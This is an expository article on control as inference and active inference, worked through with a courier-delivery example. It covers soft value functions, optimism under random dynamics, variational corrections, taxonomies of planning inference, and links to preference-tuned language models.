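# Control as inference and expected free energy minimization: two ways to make a predictive model act, and which describes preference-conditioned language models

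## How can choosing an action be treated as inference?

Control as inference and active inference are two mathematical accounts of how an agent chooses its actions. In both, the agent uses a predictive model to infer which actions are likely, assuming that things turn out well, instead of searching directly for the action with the best result. Control as inference developed in machine learning and robotics, mostly within reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it as a single account of perception, learning and action. The mathematics of the two overlaps heavily, but they differ in how goals enter the model and in whether the agent's objective includes a separate reward for gaining information. Large language models are also predictive models,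 and either theory might describe the assistants that developers make from them by shifting their output towards text people prefer.

### The model

Suppose a courier has a parcel for one of two flats, upstairs or downstairs. Without the label, the two flats are equally likely. Rain has smudged the label, but the courier reads labels like this correctly four times in five.

The state s is how things really stand: who lives where, and which door the courier is at. The observation o is what reaches the courier, first the apparent wording of the label and later the face at the door. The action a is the choice of bell. A generative model is a probability distribution over states, observations and actions together, from which one can compute what is likely to follow what. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a review of how active inference relates to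 older theories of decision, write it as a product over time steps t:

p(all s, o, a) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) p(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is a starting guess about the state. The others describe how states produce observations, how probable each action is, and how the state changes after an action (the dynamics). The dynamics factor drops out at the final step. The model can be wrong about any of these factors, so Sweeney and colleagues keep it strictly separate from the real environment.

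The courier never sees s. Theorists call this partial observability, and they call the whole set-up a partially observed Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent in this position has to act on its belief q, its current probability distribution over what it cannot observe. It updates the belief by conditioning: it throws out every combination of state and observation that conflicts with what it has just seen, and rescales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule does the arithmetic:

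p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

If the label seems to read "upstairs", the probability that the parcel belongs upstairs is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) describes a standard method for planning under partial observability. The method treats the belief itself as the state and replaces the reward with its expected value under that belief, which turns the problem into an ordinary, fully observed one.

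### Entropy, divergence, information, free energy

Both theories lean on four quantities. All of them use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H[p] = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. Before reading the label, the courier's belief about the two flats has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Afterwards, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is about 0.50 nats.

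The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence is zero only when q and p are identical, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to something p rules out. The order of q and p matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is 0.19 nats from the courier's 80–20 belief to the original 50–50, and 0.22 nats in the other direction.

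Mutual information is the amount by which one variable, on average, reduces uncertainty about another:

I(s; o) = H[p(s)] − E[ H[p(s | o)] ]

where E is the average over the observations that might arrive. For the smudged label this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. That matches the KL divergence from the new belief to the old one, and the match is general: mutual information is the expected divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. A telephone call to a sender who knows the address would be worth the full 0.69. These figures would be the same if the courier did not care at all where the parcel went, which is worth remembering when a theory builds information into an agent's goals.

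Variational free energy is the least intuitive of the four. Exact use of Bayes' rule requires p(o), which is a sum over every possible hidden state. With two flats that is trivial; with a realistic model it is usually out of reach. The workaround is to pick a belief q from some manageable family and adjust it until it minimizes

F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

where E_q is the average under q. A little algebra shows why this works:

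F = −ln p(o) + KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) )

The first term is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on q. The second is the divergence between the belief and the exact answer, which is never negative. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and equals it only when the belief is exactly right. For the courier, the surprise of reading "upstairs" is ln 2, or 0.69. The correct belief of 80–20 gives F = 0.69, while a courier who ignores the label and stays at 50–50 has F = 0.92.

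Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, give a third reading of F as "complexity minus accuracy", where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well it accounts for the data. They also warn against confusing F with the free energy of thermodynamics. F scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived, but an agent choosing an action has not yet seen the observation that will follow. Much of the later conflict between the two theories comes from this gap.

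### Why a good predictor can be a bad agent

Suppose the courier's model is perfect, and suppose that it gives each bell a probability of one half whatever the label seems to read. Now infer the action from the label. The calculation multiplies the prior probability of each bell by the total probability of all the futures that might follow it, and that total is one, whichever bell the courier rings. So

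p(a | o) = p(a)

and the answer is a coin flip. The model contains the fact that the upstairs bell will probably bring the addressee to the door, but nothing in the calculation makes that future count for more than the one where a stranger answers. If the model's actions come instead from records of couriers who followed a smudged label 60% of the time, inference returns 60%. Records of excellent couriers would yield excellent deliveries, by imitation.

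Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial that much later work builds on, also notes that a bare model of states and actions includes no reward or cost, so it cannot solve a control problem. He calls p(a | s) the action prior and stresses that it is not the probability that an action is a good one. He usually makes it uniform, which loses no generality because a non-uniform prior can be replaced by adding ln p(a | s) to the reward. The distinction between what an agent habitually does and what it is after is therefore less sharp than it seems. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, call the problem without rewards "value-free" inference and treat it as the common starting point of active inference and control as inference.

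There are two standard ways to add the missing value. Control as inference leaves the model of the world unchanged, adds a yes/no variable O that means "this went well", and conditions on O = 1. If going well means that the addressee opens the door, conditioning raises the probability of ringing the upstairs bell from 0.5 to 0.8. Active inference adds no variable and instead builds the goal into the model as a preference prior p~(o), a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. The agent then favours actions whose predicted observations resemble this prior. If p~ gives 0.99 to the addressee opening, the forecast for the upstairs bell is 0.43 nats from the preference prior and the forecast for the downstairs bell is 3.19, so the agent favours the upstairs bell. (The full score in active inference also credits the agent for expected information gain.) According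 to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world separate from the goals, while active inference deliberately biases the model towards them.

### Where the two ideas came from

Friston, Adams and Montague trace the link between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who recognized a formal equivalence between optimal control and estimation when he devised his filter, a method for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements. They credit Cooper and Shachter with the first attempts to replace reward with an auxiliary random variable and then condition on it. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, date the beginnings of the approach to the 1980s. They describe an agent that assumes its actions will yield reward, then works backwards to the actions that make this assumption most plausible. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as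 a model of planned behavior*, compares this to perception. A sensor system computes a distribution over states given observations, and the same methods, applied to action selection, compute a distribution over actions.

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, turned this idea into a definite method by treating actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computing their posterior distribution, given that the agent reaches a goal state within a fixed number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the method requires choosing the number of steps in advance, more or less arbitrarily, and that the most probable action sequence need not maximize expected reward.

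They solved this by imagining a mixture of problems of every possible length T, each of which gives a yes/no reward only at its last step. Length T has weight (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The probability of receiving the reward then equals (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, so finding the policy that makes reward most probable is equivalent to finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return.

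They used expectation maximization to find it. This general procedure alternates between inferring hidden variables and updating parameters. In its standard form, each round conditions on reward and uses the resulting action probabilities as the starting policy for the next round. One round is not enough in the courier example. It gives the upstairs bell a probability of 0.8, and a courier following that policy delivers 68% of parcels at the first attempt, compared with 80% for one who always rings upstairs. The probability rises to 0.94 after a second round and 0.98 after a third, approaching the best policy of always ringing upstairs.

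Toussaint and Storkey tested a greedier version, which immediately selects the best action, on a maze of 100 by 100 cells where one move in five went in a random direction. In the cells that the agent had a real chance of visiting, it found the same policies as two textbook algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration. They say that with exact inference their method is effectively policy iteration, but the reformulation also allows approximate inference methods to be used on problems too large to solve exactly.

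According to Levine, several other lines of work share the same basic framework and objective, though their names and derivations differ. He lists Todorov's Kalman duality, Kappen's KL-divergence control, Ziebart's maximum entropy reinforcement learning and Toussaint's version of stochastic optimal control. By 2012, according to Botvinick and Toussaint, the field had settled on a common formulation, which is to minimize the KL divergence between the states and actions that the current policy produces and those one would infer by assuming future reward.

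Active inference started from a different question, that of how living things stay within the narrow range of states in which they can survive. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel answered that an organism acts to keep its sensations unsurprising. Since it cannot compute surprise directly, it minimizes free energy instead, by changing its beliefs through perception or by acting to change what its senses receive.

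Their demonstration used the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a car must park near the top of a hill that its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope. The researchers built a training environment whose forces carried the car to the summit without any action by the simulated agent. Over 16 trials, the agent learned to expect that motion. The researchers then removed those forces and let the agent act. It acted to cancel the mismatch between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed, and the car backed up, gathered speed and climbed the hill.

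Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel say they did this without invoking reward or value. That is true of the car, which never received a reward signal, but less so of the experiment, because the researchers chose the summit as the target and tuned the training environment until it brought the car there. The goal had moved from a reward function into a learned expectation. Friston, Adams and Montague made roughly this point in 2012, arguing that prior beliefs can absorb the cost functions of optimal control, and that any optimal policy can be equivalently stated as a belief about which states the agent will pass through.

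### Language models

A language model is a generative model of text. Given any passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Prompting is conditioning in the plain sense defined above, since the model outputs a distribution over continuations given the prompt. The action is choosing the next token. The text so far is fully visible to the model, but much of what determines a good answer is hidden, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request.

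A language model trained only on raw text is also a fair example of a value-free model. Its action prior comes from human writing, so it continues a question with whatever tends to follow such questions, which may be a good answer, a poor one or another question. Developers then add preferences, either by training with a label that marks preferred text and conditioning on that label, or by tuning the model on human judgements until preferred text becomes more probable. The first method looks a lot like conditioning on O = 1, and the second at least resembles a change of prior.

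Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, study policies made by conditioning a generative model on a goal at every step. They note that prompting conditions a language model only in a formal sense, and they describe it as an open problem what exactly this conditioning is and how it relates to tuning by reinforcement learning.

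## How does conditioning on an optimality variable produce a policy?

The courier who conditioned on an open door had one decision to make, and it could go well in only one way. Most tasks take several steps, and their results are better or worse rather than simply good or bad. Levine deals with both problems by giving every time step its own yes/no variable Oₜ, whose probability depends on the reward at that step:

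p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) )

Drawn as a graph, this is the same chain of states and actions as before, with an extra arrow from each state and action to their own O. No arrows lead out of O, so adding it to the model changes no prediction about the world until the agent conditions on Oₜ = 1 at every step. (The agent sees the state directly in this derivation, so observations o drop out.)

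A probability cannot exceed one, so this definition only works if rewards are zero or negative. A reward of 0 makes O = 1 certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −5 gives it less than 0.01. If some rewards are positive but they have a maximum, subtracting that maximum from every reward makes the definition work. Rewards of 3 and 1 become 0 and −2, and the better action is still e², or about 7.4, times as likely to produce O = 1.

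The shift is harmless when the number of steps is fixed, because every trajectory then loses the same total reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), which builds learning agents on this kind of conditioning, limits the claim to that case. If the agent can stop early, the shift can change which behavior is best. For example, an agent that earned 1 for every step it kept going has no reason to continue once each step earns 0, unless the reward for idle steps after stopping also drops to −1.

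Levine also shows that we can avoid the restriction by treating exp(r) as an unnormalized weight on each state and action instead of a probability. The variable O then disappears from the model, and inference gives the same answers, so O is a notational convenience. The name "optimality variable" is also a little misleading, because in a task where every action has a large negative reward, O = 1 is improbable even for the best action.

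### Which trajectories become probable

A trajectory τ is a complete sequence of states and actions. Write O = 1 without a subscript to mean that Oₜ = 1 at every step. Each Oₜ depends only on its own state and action, so the probability of O = 1 given a trajectory is a product of exponentials, which is the exponential of a sum. With a uniform action prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | O = 1) ∝ [ p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

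The bracketed factor is the probability of this sequence of states, given the actions. The other factor is the exponential of the total reward.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the bracketed term is 1 for every trajectory that can happen and 0 for every other. The probability of a possible trajectory then depends only on its total reward, and each extra unit of reward makes it e times as probable. Finding the most probable trajectory is therefore ordinary planning.

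### Working backwards to a policy

A policy has to give action probabilities in each state, including states that the best plan never visits. To get one, Levine computes two quantities, known as backward messages, starting from the last step:

βₜ(s, a) = p( O = 1 from step t onwards | sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

βₜ(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) βₜ(s, a)

The first is the probability that everything goes well from now on if the agent takes action a. The second averages this over the action prior. At the final step, β(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)). At earlier steps, things have to go well now and also later:

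βₜ(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) × Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Once the agent knows its current state, earlier successes carry no further information about what to do, so the policy needs only these messages. Bayes' rule gives it as a ratio:

p(a | s, O = 1) = p(a | s) βₜ(s, a) / βₜ(s)

The logarithms of the messages are easier to interpret. Let Q(s, a) = ln βₜ(s, a) and V(s) = ln βₜ(s). (The capital Q is the standard letter and has nothing to do with the belief q.) With a uniform prior, and the same number of actions in every state, the prior only contributes a constant at each step, which one can drop. Then

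V(s) = ln Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) )

p(a | s, O = 1) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

V is a soft maximum of the Q values. It is at least as large as the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For two actions with Q values of −1 and −10, V is almost exactly −1. If both actions have a Q of −1, V is about −0.31, so V is higher when there are two good options instead of one.

Under deterministic dynamics, the sum over next states has only one term, and the recursion becomes

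Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This is the Bellman backup, the basic step of dynamic programming, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The only change is that V is a soft maximum over actions instead of a hard one. That is why the literature calls Q and V "soft" value functions. (If the dynamics are random, the exact recursion replaces V(s′) with ln E[exp V(s′)], which leans towards lucky outcomes.)

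### A delivery in two steps

Suppose the label is now perfectly legible and the courier only has to get upstairs. The courier first chooses between the front door, which leads to a hall with a lift and a staircase, and the back door, which leads to a yard with a service lift and a fire escape. Nothing is random, and the rewards are negative because they represent effort.

| First action | Second action | Rewards | Total | Probability given O = 1 |
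|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | Lift | −0.5, −1.5 | −2.0 | 27% |
| Front door | Stairs | −0.5, −1.5 | −2.0 | 27% |
| Back door | Service lift | −1.0, −0.5 | −1.5 | 45% |
| Back door | Fire escape | −1.0, −4.0 | −5.0 | 1% |

The backward pass starts with the second action, where Q is the reward. In the hall, V = ln(e^−1.5 + e^−1.5) = −0.81. In the yard, V = ln(e^−0.5 + e^−4) = −0.47. One step earlier, the front door has Q = −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31 and the back door has Q = −1.0 − 0.47 = −1.47. The soft maximum of these is −0.69, so the policy takes the front door with probability exp(−1.31 + 0.69), which is 54%, and the back door with probability 46%.

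So the most probable trajectory, which is also the best plan, goes through the back door, but the more probable first action is the front door. This is because the policy adds up the probabilities of each door's continuations, and the front door has two decent ones while the back door has only one. Ordinary dynamic programming with a hard maximum would give −2.0 for the front door and −1.5 for the back, so it would always choose the back.

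### Reward scale and action prior

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes this policy, though it makes no difference to an ordinary reward maximizer. If the courier's rewards double, the probability of the back door rises from 46% to 58%, and if they grow tenfold it rises to 99%. Scaling up the rewards widens the gaps between Q values, so the soft maximum approaches a hard one. Many papers make the scale explicit by writing exp(r/α), where α is called the temperature. Ordinary reward maximization is the limit as α goes to zero.

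Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that at any temperature above zero the policy is suboptimal for the original reward and gives some probability even to catastrophic actions. As a mild example, at the original reward scale the courier climbs the fire escape about once in 74 deliveries, though there is never a reason to. Anyone using this method therefore has to get the size of the rewards right as well as their order.

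The action prior matters in a similar way. For a whole sequence of actions u with total cost S(u), *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the resulting distribution as

q(u) ∝ p(u) × exp( −β S(u) )

where β is a constant that sets how much cost matters, as 1/α does above. Habit and reward multiply. If the courier takes the front door nine times in ten out of habit, conditioning on O = 1 gives the front door a probability of 91%, compared with 54% under the uniform prior. A nine-to-one habit is worth ln 9, or 2.2 units of reward. Tenfold rewards overcome it, and the back door gets 89% despite the habit. But no finite reward can rescue an action whose prior probability is zero, because the posterior will be zero too.

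### What the policy maximizes

The policy above does not maximize expected reward, so what does it maximize? Let q(a | s) be any candidate policy and q(τ) the distribution over trajectories it produces. Exact inference finds the q(τ) that matches p(τ | O = 1), which is the one that brings the KL divergence between them to zero. Under deterministic dynamics, the dynamics terms in the two distributions cancel, and what remains is

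KL( q(τ) ‖ p(τ | O = 1) ) = constant − E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln q(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

The average of −ln q(a | s) is the entropy of the policy, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing expected reward plus policy entropy. Researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning. With a non-uniform prior, the entropy term becomes a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from that prior, and the result is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

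The courier's inferred policy has an expected reward of −1.82 and an entropy of 1.13 nats, which add up to −0.69, the soft value of the starting state. Always using the service lift has a higher expected reward, −1.5, but no entropy, so its total is only −1.5.

The entropy term also covers future steps, so the agent moves towards states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. Levine distinguishes this from a common heuristic, also called entropy regularization, that only makes the policy more random in the states it visits.

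Maximizing reward plus entropy sometimes produces a much worse policy than maximizing reward alone. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a small deterministic problem in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1, twice. A negative first number leads to a good state, where a second number within 0.1 of zero earns +1 and anything else earns −20. A positive first number leads to a bad state, where every choice earns −1. The best policy is to go to the good state and then pick a number near zero. But the soft value of the good state is about ln(0.2 × e) = −0.61, because only a narrow range of actions works there, while the soft value of the bad state is about ln(2 × e^−1) = −0.31, because all actions are equally acceptable. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy, learned to go to the bad state. Proximal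 policy optimization, the paper's comparison from outside the maximum entropy family, learned to go to the good one.

This is what the algorithm converges to, so more training would not help. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the entropy term produce an arbitrary policy at a chosen state without changing the true optimum. I would not read too much into the toy problem, which sets the temperature to 1, because the good state has the higher soft value at temperatures below about 0.86. In a more practical test on a simulated quadrotor, soft actor-critic learned to follow a path under simplified dynamics but failed under realistic ones, while proximal policy optimization succeeded. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that maximum entropy methods are unsuitable for control, and they note that soft actor-critic generally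 does well on standard benchmarks.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, objects to the entropy term on different grounds. He wants randomness in behaviour to reflect uncertainty about which policy is best, so he infers whole deterministic policies, each weighted by the exponential of its expected reward. In one example, the first action ends the task with a reward of 1, and the second earns nothing and may return the agent to the same state. His method picks the rewarding action 73% of the time, however likely the return is. If the chance of returning is 90%, maximizing reward plus entropy picks it only 22% of the time, because each return gives the agent another chance to be rewarded for acting randomly.

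### How much depends on the exponential

Probability theory doesn't require p(O = 1) to be exp(r). Rawat calls this choice a modelling assumption, chosen so that the posterior matches entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) calls it a mathematical trick that makes the log-likelihood of optimality equal to the reward. The derivation therefore shows that conditioning on O maximizes reward plus entropy if O is defined this way, not that rational agents ought to maximize reward plus entropy.

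Defining the probability of O = 1 differently produces a different agent. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a study of choice among options with drifting payoffs, instead uses the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−r), with a discount on later rewards. This allows positive rewards without shifting them, but it shrinks the differences in probability between them. Ignoring the discount, a reward of 3 is only 1.3 times as likely to produce O = 1 as a reward of 1, compared with 7.4 times under the exponential. One can also drop the graded reward and condition on a definite event at the end, such as the parcel having arrived. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats this as a related but separate method, because conditioning on success reweights the existing policy once by Bayes' rule instead of setting up a new control problem to solve by repeated policy search.

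Conditioning on success at every step is also a choice. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* compares it with conditioning on success at least once, in a task where a simulated robot arm throws a block at a target. The average distance between block and target was about the same (0.59 for every step, 0.61 for at least once), but the closest approach was 0.36 for every step and 0.25 for at least once. A gap in this direction is expected, since an agent that only needs to succeed once can do badly the rest of the time. With five trials and a spread of about 0.2 in each figure, though, the gap could easily be noise. A second task, in which a simulated running robot had to reach a position, showed a larger gap in the same direction.

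## Why does conditioning on success make an agent too optimistic, and what corrects it?

The courier's two-step delivery was deterministic. Suppose the courier now has to choose between the road, which always has a reward of −3, and a shortcut through a yard with a gate at the far end. The gate is open one day in ten, and the shortcut then has a reward of 0. On other days the courier has to turn back, and the reward is −10. The expected reward of the shortcut is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the road is much better on average. But a courier who starts with no preference between the routes and conditions on O = 1 takes the shortcut about 67% of the time.

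### One good outcome dominates

The backward recursion still holds when the dynamics are random. The message for an action is exp(r) times the average message of the states it might lead to. In logarithms this becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ exp V(s′) ]

where E is the average over next states under p(s′ | s, a). If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r + V(s′) as before. If several are possible, the agent averages exp V instead of V, and bad outcomes shrink to almost nothing, because exp(0) is 1 and exp(−10) is 0.000045. For the shortcut,

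Q = ln( 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000045 ) = ln 0.10004 = −2.30

The road has a Q of −3, so the shortcut looks better, and the agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.10004 / (0.10004 + 0.0498), or 67%. Levine calls this backup "peculiar". An agent that follows it may take extremely risky actions if they have some chance of a high reward.

If an action can lead to an outcome with probability p and value V, its Q is at least r + V + ln p, whatever the other outcomes are. The other outcomes can therefore lower Q by at most ln(1/p) below r + V, which is 2.3 for a one-in-ten chance and 13.8 for one in a million. If the penalty for finding the gate shut were 1,000 instead of 10, the expected reward of the shortcut would drop to −900, and the courier would still take it 67% of the time.

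Scaling up the rewards makes this worse. In the deterministic delivery, multiplying the rewards by ten made the courier choose the best plan 99% of the time. Here, the same scaling makes the courier almost certain to take the shortcut, because the road's Q falls to −30 while the shortcut's stays at −2.3. Scaling the rewards down helps a little, but no positive scale brings the probability of the shortcut below 26%.

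### What the agent believes about the gate

Conditioning on success also changes the forecast of what the world will do. By Bayes' rule,

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) β(s′) / Σₓ p(x | s, a) β(x)

where x runs over all possible next states. States from which things can go well gain probability at the expense of the others. Given that the courier takes the shortcut, the probability that the gate is open rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.10004 = 0.9996.

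This accurately describes good days. Suppose couriers chose their routes by coin flip, and a clerk kept each day's record with probability exp(r). About two-thirds of the kept records would show the shortcut, and the gate would be open in nearly all of those. A courier who uses these records to forecast tomorrow expects an average reward of about −1 but gets about −7. Conditioning a sequence model on a high past return risks the same mistake, because some of those returns came from luck.

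Levine explains the problem by writing down what exact inference optimizes. With a uniform action prior and a known starting state, it finds the q that maximizes

E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln q(aₜ | sₜ) − KL( q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ‖ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ) ]

The first two terms are reward and policy entropy, as in the deterministic case. The third is a penalty for believing in dynamics that differ from the true ones. The agent therefore acts as if it could change how the world behaves, with a penalty of one unit of reward per nat of divergence. For the courier, believing that the gate will be open adds a penalty of 2.30 nats but improves the expected reward from −9 to almost 0, so maximizing the objective leads the agent to adopt that belief. In a deterministic world, the penalty for any such change is infinite.

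If the starting state is uncertain, conditioning on success also changes the agent's belief about that state. The courier with the smudged label had good reason to be 80% sure that the parcel belonged upstairs. Given that the courier rings upstairs and the addressee opens, that belief becomes 100%.

An agent can have the distorted belief without choosing the worse route. Suppose we define the probability of O = 1 as 1 + r/10 instead of exp(r). Then the road succeeds with probability 0.7 and the shortcut with probability 0.1, and conditioning on success gives the shortcut a probability of 12.5%. Repeating the step, with the new probabilities as the action prior, lowers it to 2%. This definition ranks the routes correctly because it is linear in reward, so its average puts them in the same order as average reward. Toussaint and Storkey's mixture over problem lengths works for the same reason.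 But a courier who takes the shortcut and conditions on success would still be certain that the gate is open.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction is to forbid the agent from changing its beliefs about the dynamics. Instead of computing the exact posterior over trajectories, we look for the closest distribution to it of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) q(aₜ | sₜ)

The approximation keeps the true starting state and dynamics and lets only the policy q(a | s) vary. This is an example of structured variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the best member of a restricted family. With the true dynamics fixed, the KL penalty in the objective is zero, leaving expected reward plus policy entropy, the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning. When the dynamics are random, only this restricted version of inference maximizes this objective.

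In the backward pass, V is still the soft maximum of the Q values and the policy is still exp(Q − V). The only change is that the average over next states is now an ordinary one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

The shortcut's Q is −9 and the road's stays at −3, so the courier takes the road with probability 1 / (1 + e^−6), or 99.8%. As in the deterministic case, the policy now approaches ordinary reward maximization as the rewards are scaled up.

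Fixing the dynamics also lets an agent with no model of its environment estimate the objective from sampled experience. The unrestricted objective contains the logarithm of the true transition probabilities, which Levine points out is awkward for such an agent. These terms cancel when the dynamics are fixed.

However, this is no longer exact inference. The objective is a lower bound on ln p(O = 1), up to a constant, and equals it only when the exact posterior leaves the dynamics unchanged. For the courier, the exact value is −1.90 and the bound reaches −3.00. Better optimization will not close this gap of 1.1 nats, because it measures how much the exact answer relied on luck. Bayes' rule does not specify that the courier controls the route but not the gate, so whoever builds the model has to add that information by choosing which factors to freeze. Levine admits that the departure from ordinary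 graphical models is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", but takes some comfort in its being a standard variational method.

### Changing the entropy term

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, a paper from Google DeepMind, approach the problem differently. They point out that researchers who write about "planning as inference" mean several different calculations by it. Each one can be written as a search for the q that maximizes a score with two parts. One part is the same for all of them, and consists of the expected reward plus the expected log-probability of the states under the true dynamics. The other part is an entropy term, and this is the only place where they differ:

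| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The full posterior over trajectories | H(s′, a \| s) |
| Planning | The best policy | H(s′ \| s, a) |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed plan, averaging over states | H(s′, a \| s) − H(a) |
| MAP | The single most probable trajectory | 0 |

(MAP stands for maximum a posteriori. Every type except MAP also includes the entropy of the first state.) Marginal inference is the conditioning described so far. Since H(s′, a | s) = H(a | s) + H(s′ | s, a), removing the policy entropy H(a | s) from marginal inference gives planning inference. This removal is the planning correction.

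The planning correction does not cure the courier by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues multiply the rewards by a constant λ inside the exponential and divide the final score by λ. If we also let α be the weight on policy entropy, their general objective is

E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α ln q(aₜ | sₜ) − (1/λ) KL( q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ‖ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ) ]

So 1/λ is the price of luck, and the planning correction sets α to zero without changing that price. As λ approaches zero, luck becomes infinitely expensive and the believed dynamics have to match the true ones. The four combinations give the courier very different habits:

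| | λ = 1 | λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Exact conditioning: shortcut 67% | Maximum entropy reinforcement learning: shortcut 0.2% |
| α = 0 | Planning inference, risk-seeking: shortcut 100% | Planning inference, expected reward: shortcut 0% |

With λ = 1, the planning correction makes things worse. It removes the randomness in the courier's choice, so the courier always takes the shortcut, which has the better exponential score. The road scores better only when λ is below about 0.77. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call λ a risk parameter and prove that the score approaches the best expected reward as λ goes to zero. They also show that Levine's method belongs in the top right corner of the table.

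### Reacting to what happens

The entropy term also matters because a policy, unlike a fixed plan, can respond to events. Marginal MAP looks for the best fixed plan, so it undervalues any action that works well only if the agent can adapt later. MAP has the same problem, and also judges an action by one trajectory instead of averaging over many. At any given λ, neither method ever overestimates the achievable score.

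Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a small task to show this optimism. An agent moves among six locations and earns a reward at the end only if it finishes at the goal. A dial starts at its highest setting, where one action takes the agent straight to the goal from any other location, but the correct action depends on the location. Turning the dial down to zero makes every movement action lead to the goal, but cuts the reward from 1 to 0.33.

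The paper's own algorithm, value belief propagation, approximates planning inference by passing messages between the parts of a problem. It left the dial alone, waited, jumped at the last step and earned 1. A planner based on marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the dial down and earned 0.33. Replanning at every step did not prevent this, because each new plan was again a fixed sequence. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

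They then generated 5,000 random problems, small enough to compute most types of inference exactly, and varied how random the dynamics were. When the dynamics were highly random, value belief propagation, which is an approximation, beat all the other types of inference, including the ones computed exactly. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The theory predicts this, since MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference have the same optimum in a deterministic world. Marginal inference estimated the achievable score badly, but still chose good actions when there was little randomness.

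The last test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems each. Four are almost deterministic, with less than 5% of the maximum possible entropy in their dynamics, and value belief propagation was competitive with the best existing methods on them. The other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, average 18% and 23%. On those, value belief propagation clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a sophisticated planner based on marginal MAP. These results support the broad claim that the usual types of inference suit only environments with low randomness, but they are a weak test of it because no domain was as random as the synthetic problems where value belief propagation dominated.

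These experiments mostly measure whether a method accounts for its own later choices. They also don't provide evidence about gambles like the courier's. The synthetic problems have a single all-or-nothing reward at the end, so the best policy is the one most likely to get it, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. In the competition, the marginal MAP planner already used the λ = 0 version of its objective.

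Work on active inference suggests the same. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) reports that inferring policies beats inferring plans when transitions are random. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) adds the planning correction to active inference and reports only modest gains from the correction itself.

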